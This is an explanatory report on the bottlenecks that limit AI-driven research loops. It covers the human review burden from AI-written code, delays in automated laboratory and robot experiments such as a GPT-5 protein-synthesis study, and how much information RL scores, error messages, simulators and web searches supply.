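Newman and colleagues found similar pressure at a much larger company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the developers they asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Only 9% of those invited took part, and developers who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. But the results agree with He and colleagues' analysis of records from a different company.

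Interviewees also described faults that a revert count could miss. In one case, an AI's change fixed a bug but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often.

About 78% of respondents said using AI to review code had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI for help.

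Faster review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests automatically. It compared 689 maintainers (the people who decide what enters an open-source project) who had adopted the tool with 1,902 who hadn't used it. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote about 14% more comments on each. The tool seems to have raised the arrival rate, λ, as well as the review rate, μ.

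The extra work increasingly came from automated accounts. The number of pull requests from these accounts kept rising, while the number from people surged in the first month and later fell below the level in the comparison group. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with a Copilot review than without one, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly with one. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules and weren't AI agents, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI-written code. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

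Human comments became denser in these projects but sparser at the company that He and colleagues studied. The most likely reason is that a maintainer still made the final decision on every pull request in these projects, while the company let some changes through without a person's approval.

### Whose work gets checked

Open-source projects don't always review AI-assisted work carefully. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same projects over the same period. Of the merged pull requests that people had written with an AI agent, 79% received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% of those that people had written without one. Among merged AI-assisted pull requests from contributors who had never written any of a project's existing code, 87% got no response from another person, even though these contributors might be expected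 to get the closest attention.

The pattern reversed when an AI agent submitted a pull request under its own account. More than 98% of the merged ones got a human response, and projects rejected nearly half of all those submitted. People may look closely at work they can see came from an agent, but assume that a human who submits an agent's code has already checked it. Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained that this assumption is often wrong, because some authors submit code they haven't read.

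There are less worrying explanations. Gao and colleagues suspect that people give AI the easy tasks, which need less checking. They also didn't link accounts belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may be experienced developers using a second account.

There is less evidence from AI research itself. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code grew while human review comments per line fell, with far fewer comments on the work of automated accounts. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. This suggests that the trend has reached loops where AI helps build AI, although the drop in comments per line could partly reflect wordier code.

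### How much faster review could get

Some of the delay comes from changes being poorly prepared for review, which organisations can fix. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that few would reject a change just because an AI wrote it. The practitioners wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped.

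If a reviewer spends 15 minutes working out what a change is for and another 15 checking it, a clear explanation could nearly double the number of changes they review in an hour. Having authors review their own changes before asking anyone else to is a similar remedy, and Newman and colleagues' respondents chose it most often as one of the two most helpful. But doubling the review rate would not have been enough even at the company He and colleagues studied, where the volume of work tripled, and it would make little difference against thousands of agents. An AI can also write a convincing explanation for an incorrect change.

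Cutting back on human review may also make the remaining reviewers less accurate, because people learn a product partly by reading changes to it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% said reviewing now felt less like mentoring, and respondents were divided on whether it still helped them understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. If reviewers' understanding declines in the same way over several years, they will provide less accurate information as well as less of it, and counting completed reviews won't reveal the loss of accuracy.

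Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test people's understanding by picking a piece of research or code and asking those responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The loop would again have to wait for human judgement, but only on a small sample of the work, so the audits' value depends on whether occasional checks can restrain a fast loop.

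## How fast laboratory and physical experiments return results

A company can speed up human review by changing its own rules. It has less control over experiments, because cells need time to grow, chemicals to react and robots to move. But experiments also involve a lot of ordinary waiting, and the total time doesn't show how much of it a better-organised laboratory could remove.

### Natural and logistical delay

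An experiment's natural delay is the time it would take if everything were ready in advance and nobody had to queue. Its logistical delay is all the other time, such as time spent ordering materials, preparing samples, waiting for a machine and getting approval. Animal and human trials can have very long natural delays. If a trial tests whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, the full result can't be known until five years after the last patient joins.

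Money and better organisation can cut logistical delays, but they can't speed up the natural processes that a given experiment has to wait for. The view that slow sources hold AI loops back is therefore strongest for experiments where those processes account for most of the wait.

The times below come from several fields. AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* describes automated chemistry. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) covers a robotic laboratory for battery materials. *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues, 2025) covers the training of a robot arm. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a language model connected to a biology laboratory. The longest time is an estimate for new materials in *AI4X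 Roadmap* (2025).

| Experiment | Time | What takes the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt by a robot arm to reach an object | 6 seconds, plus 4 to reset | Movement | Parsaee and colleagues |
| X-ray scan of a powder | 8 minutes | Measurement | Fei and colleagues |
| Measuring a ten-minute reaction in a flow of chemicals | 20–30 minutes | Waiting for the reaction to settle | AIChE |
| One learning run on a robot arm | 2 hours | 720 attempts and resets | Parsaee and colleagues |
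| Making a protein without living cells | 20 hours | Reaction | Smith and colleagues |
| Making a battery material from powders | 21 hours | Heating and cooling | Fei and colleagues |
| One round of the GPT-5 study | About 30 days | Mostly logistics | Smith and colleagues |
| Turning a laboratory discovery into a product | 10–20 years | Both kinds of delay | *AI4X Roadmap* |

Two of these times come from the same study, in which the reaction took 20 hours but the loop's rounds were about a month apart.

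### Six rounds in six months

Smith and colleagues work, or used to work, at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston. Both companies funded the study. The study aimed to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the machinery of broken-up cells. The test protein glows green, so the brightness of a mixture shows how much protein it has made.

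In each round, GPT-5 designed a set of mixtures and a program checked that the laboratory could make them. Robots then prepared the mixtures on plates with 384 small wells, incubated them and measured the glow. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

The six rounds used 480 plates and, according to Smith and colleagues, 29,527 different mixtures. That total is approximate, since their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a larger figure of 36,000 mixtures, which seems to cover the whole project. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025.

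Six rounds in six months is about 730 hours per round, and the planned incubation was 20 hours:

730 / 20 ≈ 36

The average round therefore took about 36 times as long as the incubation. By the waiting-limit formula, the loop could run up to about 36 times faster even if incubation took just as long.

Smith and colleagues mention several causes of delay but mostly don't say how long each one lasted. Incubation sometimes stretched to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, but ten extra hours are a tiny part of a month. A more serious problem in the first round was that copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of their average on some plates. Staff had to change several ingredient solutions and test the new ones by hand, which brought the median spread down to 17%.

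GPT-5 also suggested ingredients that the laboratory didn't have, so staff bought those they could find for the third and fourth rounds. After the third round, they switched to a new DNA design and a better way of preparing the cell extract. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. The extract required an overnight culture and then fermentation, which both take time. But the laboratory could freeze and store the extract, so the loop didn't have to wait for new cells in every round.

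The last three rounds took two months in total, which leaves about four months for the first three. The average length of a round therefore fell from about 40 days to 20, even though the laboratory ran almost the same number of plates in each half (242 and 238). The planned incubation was still 20 hours, so nearly all of the time saved must have come from logistics.

Even the 20 hours of incubation were partly a choice, since some plates spent only six hours in a different incubator that shook them. Which incubator a plate went into depended on availability.

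The average time also depends on how the laboratory grouped its work. In the last two months, it tested about 250 mixtures a day, so it could have sent results to GPT-5 every day or two, in dozens of small rounds instead of three large ones. The staff would have had more preparation to do, and each round would have given the model less information. But if each good idea depended on the last result, smaller rounds might have been much faster without any new equipment.

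### High bandwidth with long latency

A rough calculation shows how much information a round brought in. Let s be the model's uncertainty about a mixture's yield before the test, and e the error that remains in the measurement. If both follow a bell curve, one test provides

½ log₂(1 + s²/e²) bits

The median spread between copies was 17%, and averaging four copies halves the error to 8.5%. If GPT-5 could predict a yield only to within about 50%, each mixture would provide about 2.6 bits, and an average round of 4,900 mixtures would provide about 13,000 bits. The total would be about 8,000 bits if the uncertainty were 25%, or about 17,500 bits if it were 100%.

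These figures are probably too high because many mixtures share ingredients, so one result helps to predict another. By the measure used for the expert typist, 13,000 bits is only about 20 minutes of copying, but the typist is copying existing text, and nobody knew the yields of these mixtures before the experiments.

The automated laboratory completed about 4,900 tests in a month, while a person testing one mixture at a time, with 20-hour tests run back to back, would complete about 36. But the person could use each result to choose the next test, so they could take about 36 dependent steps in the time GPT-5 took one.

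### What people still did

Smith and colleagues say that human work in the laboratory was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of contributions includes more tasks. Eight people did that work and the manual experiments, six monitored the laboratory remotely, and others made the cell extract, the DNA and the ingredient solutions. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions that controlled the machines, while GPT-5 filled in only the amounts of each ingredient. OpenAI acknowledges that improving the protocols and handling the ingredients required human oversight.

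This makes it hard to know how much of the 40% saving came from the loop. Costs fell and yields rose sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had a computer, internet access and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the better DNA and cell extract arrived at the same time. The paper may have saved a lot of waiting, because it contained results that another laboratory had already collected.

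The study is also narrow, because it optimised the production of only one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them.

### Small wells as a proxy

The 384-well plates were a proxy for the benchmark, which was the cost of making protein in 2-millilitre tubes. Robots could test thousands of mixtures in the plates, but people had to test the tubes by hand. Both formats incubated for about 20 hours, so the plates allowed more tests but did not return results sooner.

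The same mixture behaves differently in a tube than in a small well, probably because the reaction needs oxygen. A mixture in a tube has five times as much surface per cubic millimetre of liquid as one in a small well. The table shows the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues report, with yields in grams of protein per litre.

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes | Yield in 96-well plates | Yield in 384-well plates |
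|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Mixture A was the cheapest in tubes but had the lowest yield of the six in small wells. The ingredients cost the same in either format, so A would have cost about $4,400 a gram in small wells, compared with about $1,700 for mixture E. A loop that received results only from the small wells would have ranked E above A.

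That mistake would have been fairly minor, since E costs only 10% more than A in tubes. E's yield in small wells is also uncertain, because individual wells varied a lot. A more serious possibility is that the small wells screened out mixtures that would have been even better in tubes. The table can't show whether this happened, because it leaves out mixtures that failed the first screening. For the same reason, the poor agreement between small wells and tubes for these six mixtures doesn't show that small wells are a poor guide overall. They may still be good at separating promising mixtures from hopeless ones.

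Whether small wells or tubes are the accurate test depends on what the protein is for. Someone who plans to make proteins in small wells should choose C or E, because tube results would be a misleading proxy for that use. The laboratory could test a random sample of rejected mixtures in tubes to find out how much the screening missed.

### Learning on a real robot

Robot experiments also have built-in delays, because an arm takes time to move. Parsaee and colleagues trained a robot arm to use a camera to find a red bean bag and stay close to it. Each learning run had 720 six-second attempts, or 72 minutes of practice. The arm also needed about four seconds to return to its starting position after every attempt, which brought the run to two hours. The full experiment took 100 runs, or 200 hours on the arm.

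The resets took 40% of the time. They count as natural delay for this experiment, but a different task might not need them, for example if each attempt could start where the last one ended. Ten arms could have finished the 100 runs in 20 hours. Pooling the arms' experience could also have shortened a single run, although each attempt would still have taken six seconds.

A faster program can get more information out of a physical experiment of the same length. In half of the runs, the arm's program finished learning from recent data before choosing the next movement, so it could send a command only every 75 to 80 milliseconds. In the other half, it learned in the background and sent a command every 40 milliseconds. The second method performed significantly better. With small camera images, it collected 108,000 steps of experience in the same 72 minutes, compared with 57,600 for the first method.

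Better learning methods can also reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. According to *Mulligan* (2026), an early system called QT-Opt needed months of robot time across a fleet to learn to grasp objects from camera images. Two later systems, SERL and CQN, learned in minutes on a single robot. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the later systems' tasks started from a narrow range of positions. *WorldSample* (2026) still describes the cost of physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck in teaching robots to handle objects. Simulation is appealing for this reason. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), for example, a simulated robot completes about 111 hours of robot time in 3.5 hours of computing.

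### A laboratory that waits for its furnaces

The laboratory that Fei and colleagues built makes solid, lithium-conducting materials that could be useful in batteries. Its samples react with air, so the robots work inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen. They need about 19 minutes per sample to measure out powders, 20 minutes to mix them and 37 minutes to grind the finished material and prepare it for an X-ray scan. Heating takes 21 hours on average.

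Most of those 21 hours are natural delay. The furnaces heat the samples by 2 °C a minute, hold them at their highest temperature for 12 hours, and then cool without assistance. Faster cooling might save a few hours, but the material still needs time to form.

The laboratory therefore processes more samples in parallel. Each of its two furnaces can heat six samples at once if they need the same temperature programme. Between November 3 and December 26, 2025, the laboratory made and tested 352 samples. GPT-5 agents designed most of them, after people had designed the first 77.

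Running continuously for those 53 days, the furnaces could have completed about 60 cycles each and heated about 720 samples. They actually heated about half that many, so something besides heating time also limited the laboratory. Some furnaces may have run partly empty because the samples needed different temperatures. People also had to seal samples for the X-ray machine and help with the electrical tests. Fei and colleagues think full automation is technically possible, but they kept some manual work because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

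Wider batches don't remove the wait, as one of their best materials shows. An early version conducted poorly, and an agent suspected that the ingredients hadn't reacted completely at 450 °C. It tried 500 °C and later 550 °C, and a closely related material then conducted about three times as well. If each new temperature depended on the previous result, the agent needed at least two more heating cycles. If it had suspected the cause from the start, it could have planned all three temperatures together, but with two furnaces it would have had to wait for one to become free before testing the third.

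One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded, compared with four of their last 75. The agents may have learned from the results, but a difference of three samples could easily be due to chance.

### Shorter waits and wider batches

Automated laboratories that mix chemicals in a flowing stream used to wait for each reaction to settle before measuring it, which could leave them idle for up to an hour per experiment, according to North Carolina State University's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025). The university's researchers have developed a system that changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second.

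Bandwidth increased much more than speed. NC State reports at least ten times as much data over the same period. An earlier Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS, 2025) claims more than 100 times the data throughput in half the time. The researchers also have to infer from readings of a changing mixture what each reaction would have produced once it settled, so the quick readings are useful only if that inference is accurate.

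Choosing experiments well can also save time by reducing the number needed. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies and found a median "acceleration factor" of 6, meaning that a standard method needed six times as many experiments as the algorithm to reach the same result. The factor compares numbers of experiments, not speed, and the standard method was most often random choice, which is easier to beat than an expert.

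Suppose random choice needs 60 samples and the algorithm needs ten, each chosen using the previous result. With one furnace that heats one sample in 21 hours, random choice takes about 52 days and the algorithm about nine. If the laboratory can heat 12 samples at once, random choice needs only five cycles, or about four and a half days. The algorithm uses less material but still takes about nine days, because it has to run its samples one at a time. It could propose several at once, but it would then choose some of them with less information.

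Faster experiments do little for an agent that doesn't use their results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites experiments by Gupta and colleagues, who shuffled the results they gave to language-model agents. The agents' choices didn't change, which suggests that they were relying on prior knowledge.

Hur and Lee propose, but have not yet tested, an agent that tries to run fewer, better experiments and replaces some slow measurements with quick ones. For a metal part, it might use a hardness test to predict how much pulling force the part can withstand, and request the slower strength test only when the prediction is uncertain. Hidden pores could make this prediction wrong, because a hardness test can't detect them.

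Other projects mainly increase the number of experiments run at once. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes Genesis, a planned system with 1,000 tiny vessels for growing yeast. It could test many more strains in parallel, but the yeast would take just as long to grow. Automation can also shorten each round when preparation causes most of the delay. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a review of methods for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, describes automation as essential for moving from monthly rounds to weekly or daily ones.

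Moving from monthly to daily rounds would allow about 30 times as many steps that each depend on the previous result, close to the 36-fold gap in the GPT-5 study. But when a round takes a day, a 20-hour reaction fills most of it, and better logistics can save only a few more hours. Laboratories could show how close they are to that point by publishing a timestamp for each stage of a round, from the finished design to the returned result. They could then compare rounds of the same size before and after automation to separate the effect of shorter waits from that of larger batches.

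## How much new information code, simulators and web queries bring

A loop that runs a program, queries a simulator or searches the web can often get an answer within seconds, while even a well-organised laboratory may need a day. But an answer is useful only if it contains something the loop couldn't have predicted, so a fast source can return thousands of answers an hour and still bring in very little information.

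### Pass or fail

The time code takes to run varies widely. A unit test, which checks one small part of a program, often finishes within seconds. Training a small model can take hours, and Forethought estimates that training a leading one takes about three months. If each step must wait for the previous result, a loop can take 8,640 steps a day with ten-second tests but only four with six-hour training runs.

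The simplest result is a pass or a fail. If the loop expects a pass with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Chance of passing | Average information per result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit on average, though a single surprising result can carry more. A pass that had a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits, but 99 out of 100 such attempts fail, and each failure carries only about 0.015 bits.

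An agent that works on a task for eight hours and then receives one pass or fail gets at most 1 bit in 28,800 seconds. Ten-second tests run one after another for the same eight hours could bring up to 2,880 bits. A reviewer's 20-word comment contains about 100 bits, as much as the pass-or-fail results of 100 eight-hour tasks.

These figures count only the final result. During the eight hours, the agent probably ran many commands and read their output, which gave it far more information about the task than the final result does. The final result is important because many training methods use only that.

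### What a model learns from its score

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares reinforcement learning (RL) with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The essay was published on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 can reveal about 16 bits of information. Context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

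In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a score, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For long programming tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, pre-training supplies at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does on reasoning problems, and at least 3 million times as much as it does on long tasks. Ord himself puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

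Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out in *bits per sample* that a weak model also learns almost nothing from a score. Suppose the right answer is one token out of 100,000 and the model has no idea which. In pre-training, the model sees the right token and gains about 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, it finds out only whether its guess was right, which provides 0.00018 bits on average, so it would need about 5,500 guesses to gain one bit.

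Patel assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that started from nothing would therefore spend most of its training at pass rates where scores provide almost no information. This helps explain why developers pre-train a model first and why self-play succeeds, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where each game is most informative. Patel's comparison is less striking when there are few possible answers. On a true-or-false question, learning that a guess was wrong reveals the right answer.

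Both writers accept that some bits are worth more than others. Ord notes that it is nearly always useful to know whether an agent completed its task, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He also says partial credit could supply more than 1 bit per attempt, although a model might not be able to use much of it. He expects the shortage of information to reduce breadth more than depth, so models keep improving at the tasks they practise but pick up fewer unexpected skills elsewhere.

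The self-described speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning still works so quickly. Large gains can appear after as few as ten updates. If each update used 1,000 attempts, ten would supply at most 10,000 bits, which the expert typist copies in 17 minutes. The essay argues that pre-training supplies a great many bits, most of which have little to do with the task, while every bit of the score is about the task. A strong model also needs to change very little. If it already has a million possible strategies, for example, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one.

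Ord's arithmetic still holds under this explanation, but it is less alarming. Scores can quickly improve a skill a model almost has, though they couldn't teach it a language from scratch. The low bandwidth therefore mainly limits loops whose models need skills or knowledge far from what they already have.

This penalty also grows as tasks get longer, whereas a constant penalty would make every gain harder to achieve without stopping progress. If a loop moved from eight-hour tasks to tasks that ran continuously for 30 days, each attempt would bring in information 90 times more slowly. The loop could make up for this by running 90 times as many attempts at once, but it would still wait a month for the first score.

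### Error messages and logs

A failed program usually returns more than the fact that it failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an error message that reports a division by zero on line 73 and shows the input that caused it. If the fault were equally likely to be on any of the first 73 lines, the line number alone would carry about 6 bits of information.

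Their training method uses these messages. The model writes an answer, and the computer runs it and returns the output. The same model then receives the question and that output, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the ones calculated with the output. One message can therefore correct a particular mistake, whereas standard training on a low score discourages every token in the answer, including the good parts.

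Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 131 problems from programming contests. The model solved 48.8% of them with their method, compared with 41.2% with a standard method that uses only the score. Their method reached 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts.

Error messages account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the model reached 39.9% when it learned from the program's output alone, 42.6% when it learned from correct solutions found in its other attempts, and 48.3% when it learned from both. The model could identify those correct solutions only because they had passed the tests, so much of the improvement still depended on the pass/fail result.

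The method was also more accurate on science and tool-use questions where the only feedback was a score (70.2% compared with 66.6%). It learned more from the same results, which suggests that standard training doesn't use all the information it gets. So a loop isn't always limited by how much information a channel delivers.

Error messages help most when a model hardly ever succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues picked problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a correct one. At that rate, a score carries at most about 0.006 bits per attempt, and the model learns nothing from standard training until its first success. With error messages, the model needed about a third as many attempts to find solutions.

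*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model learns to write on its first attempt what it would otherwise write only after feedback. But a model has to understand the feedback to benefit from it. The weakest model that Hübotter and colleagues tested did worse with their method than with the score alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) finds that existing methods of this kind don't guarantee steady improvement and can miss the delayed effects of early decisions. Missing those effects would matter most in long tasks, where a poor choice in the first hour may cause an error in the eighth.

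Ord and Patel's critics are therefore right that a score greatly understates how much information a loop can get from running code. The advantage is clearest when a program crashes. If a training run finishes normally and the new model is slightly worse than the old one, the logs contain many measurements but may not show why the idea failed. To find out, the loop may have to run more experiments, each as slow as the first.

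### Simulated time and real time

A simulator calculates what would happen in a physical scene, one short step at a time. A graphics chip can do this for thousands of copies of the scene at once. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven robot simulators on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. Genesis was the fastest at simulating a robot arm, running 131,072 arms at once and calculating 11.1 million steps a second in total. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so the arms together gained about 31 hours of experience every second. That is 111,000 times real speed, although each arm moved at only 0.85 times real speed.

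The real arm that Parsaee and colleagues trained needed ten seconds for each attempt and reset. At Genesis's speed, a six-second attempt would take about seven seconds to simulate, but 131,072 attempts would finish together, which would take the real arm 15 days. This comparison favors the simulator, because its arms moved at random and it didn't have to produce camera images. But it shows that a simulator can have very high bandwidth without completing any single attempt sooner than a real robot would.

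Speed also depends on what the simulator has to calculate. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) reports over 100,000 steps a second for landing a spacecraft, about 15,000 for most walking and object-handling tasks, and only about 40 for digging in loose material, which it simulates particle by particle. If each digging step covered a hundredth of a second, the simulation would run at less than half real-time speed. Running more copies of the simulation didn't raise the total number of steps per second.

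For simple tasks, simulators are now fast enough that they are not the main source of delay. *GGraph* (2026) says that parallel simulation cut the time needed to train walking robots from days to minutes, and *FlashNav* (2026) describes training robots to navigate in seconds. In the *FlashNav* tests, going from 64 to 1,024 copies of one robot made the simulator about 3.9 times as fast but training only 1.69 times as fast, because the simulator was only part of the training process. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) reports that simulation still took up most of the time in most of its heavier tasks, such as simulated surgery.

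### The gap between simulation and reality

Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely the simulators matched a real collision. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and recorded the cubes' positions after five seconds. They did this 16 times, then simulated the same scene using the sizes, weights and friction they had measured. To compare the results, they paired each simulated cube with a real one in the way that minimized the total distance between pairs.

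The average distance was between 2.5 and 5.4 cm in six of the simulators and 212 cm in the seventh, Madrona, because too little friction let the cubes slide away. Some of the smaller distances would probably appear even between two sets of real trials, since a collision like this rarely ends the same way twice.

Running more copies doesn't close the gap. In the simulators Genesis and MJX, all 16 copies gave the same result, so 16 contained no more information than one. In some of the other simulators, the copies differed even though Zhang and colleagues had given them identical starting conditions. The differences came from tiny rounding errors that grew during the collision, not from anything that varied in the real trials.

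The fastest simulators were not the most accurate. ManiSkill came closest to the real cubes, but in the robot-arm test it ran only about 1/75 as many steps per second as Genesis. Madrona simulated falling cubes fastest but was by far the least accurate in the collision. These rankings come from one collision and one computer, so they may not hold for other tasks.

Detecting such errors takes real trials. Zhang and colleagues had to measure the friction of real wood before they could simulate it, and they noticed the sliding cubes in Madrona by comparing them with real ones. A loop can use a simulator without waiting for new experiments, but the simulator's accuracy depends on earlier ones.

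### What a learner can gain from computation

A simulator only works out the consequences of the rules and measurements that people put into it. By the data-processing inequality, its output can't contain more information about the world than those inputs do. The same is true of much of the code that a loop runs, because a program's output follows from the program and its input. A loop with unlimited computing power could predict the output of either, so it would learn nothing from seeing it.

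Real loops don't have unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program mentioned earlier, started with little more than the rules and worked out openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure this kind of learning. Given a fixed amount of computing, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of some data:

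total length = length of the model + length of whatever the model fails to predict

The data's epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with a given amount of computing can extract, measured by the length of the best model. The rest looks random to such a learner, even if a simple rule produced it.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells that are each either on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. They trained language models to predict what a row would look like after 48 updates:

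- **Rule 15** produces simple repeating patterns. The models soon learned to predict them perfectly, and there was little to learn.
- **Rule 30** produces rows that look random. The models made no progress.
- **Rule 54** produces a mixture of order and disorder. The models kept improving with more training and extracted much more structure than from either of the others.

All three datasets came from 8-bit rules and took the same amount of computing to produce. A limited learner can therefore learn something new from computation, but how much it learns depends heavily on what the loop computes.

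Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether structure learned from computer-generated data could help a model predict real data. One small model wrote short programs, a computer ran them, and a second model learned to predict their output. Neither model trained on human text or other real data, although the researchers used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings. The second model still became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music as the researchers used more computing power to train it.

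The choice of programs mattered here too. Cowsik and colleagues favoured programs that took the second model further in a direction in which it was already learning, and randomly chosen programs led to much slower progress. They had first considered rewarding the first model for output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are as hard to predict as possible and teach nothing, much like the output of rule 30.

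They suggest that a model needs two kinds of knowledge. One is universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, which appears in many kinds of data. The other is contingent information, meaning facts about a particular world. They express this as

error = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the error that would remain even if all three were unlimited, and the other letters are positive constants. Running self-written programs increases D_u, which shrinks the last term. But it doesn't change D_c, so the error from missing facts remains however long the loop runs.

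The formula is a proposed explanation, since Cowsik and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of knowledge separately. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The supply of useful structure in a loop can also be unsteady. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used epiplexity to study language models that set tasks for themselves, and found that the amount they could learn fluctuated dramatically from round to round.

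The distinction helps show where fast channels might be enough. In chess, the rules contain every fact that determines who wins, so a loop can improve through computation alone. A robot must handle the friction of real wood, which somebody has to measure. AI research is closer to chess in that a loop that trains and tests a model is running the actual experiment, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. A gap reappears when the loop uses small models to predict how large ones will behave, or a benchmark to predict how useful a model will be to people.

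### The web's stock and its flow

The web contains a lot of contingent information, including results from slow experiments, such as those in the paper that GPT-5 used in the protein study. Finding such results takes seconds because other people have already run the experiments.

Web queries can supply only facts that are already online. There are many of these, but new ones appear only as fast as people and instruments can discover and publish them. Suppose a field has 100,000 published results and adds 100 a day. An agent that reads one result every ten seconds would get through the existing results in about 12 days. A thousand agents splitting the work evenly would need about 17 minutes. After that, one agent or a thousand could find at most 100 new results a day.

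Faster searching therefore uses up the published information sooner, but doesn't increase the rate at which new information is published. If the loop needs a fact that nobody has published, the effective latency is the time somebody takes to discover and publish it, which may be months, even though each search takes seconds.

The stock can last longer than this example suggests, because a loop can combine old results in new ways. Two papers from different fields may together suggest a treatment that neither mentions. This is another case of learning through computation, and the loop would still need an experiment to find out whether the treatment works. The stock can also be smaller than it looks, because a model learns many common facts in pre-training and gains nothing by looking them up again.

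### Unreliable search results

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that websites are poorly suited to AI agents because they are designed for people. Search engines deliberately shuffle some of their top results, personalised pages show different things to different users, and listings may be out of date. Response times also vary by orders of magnitude.

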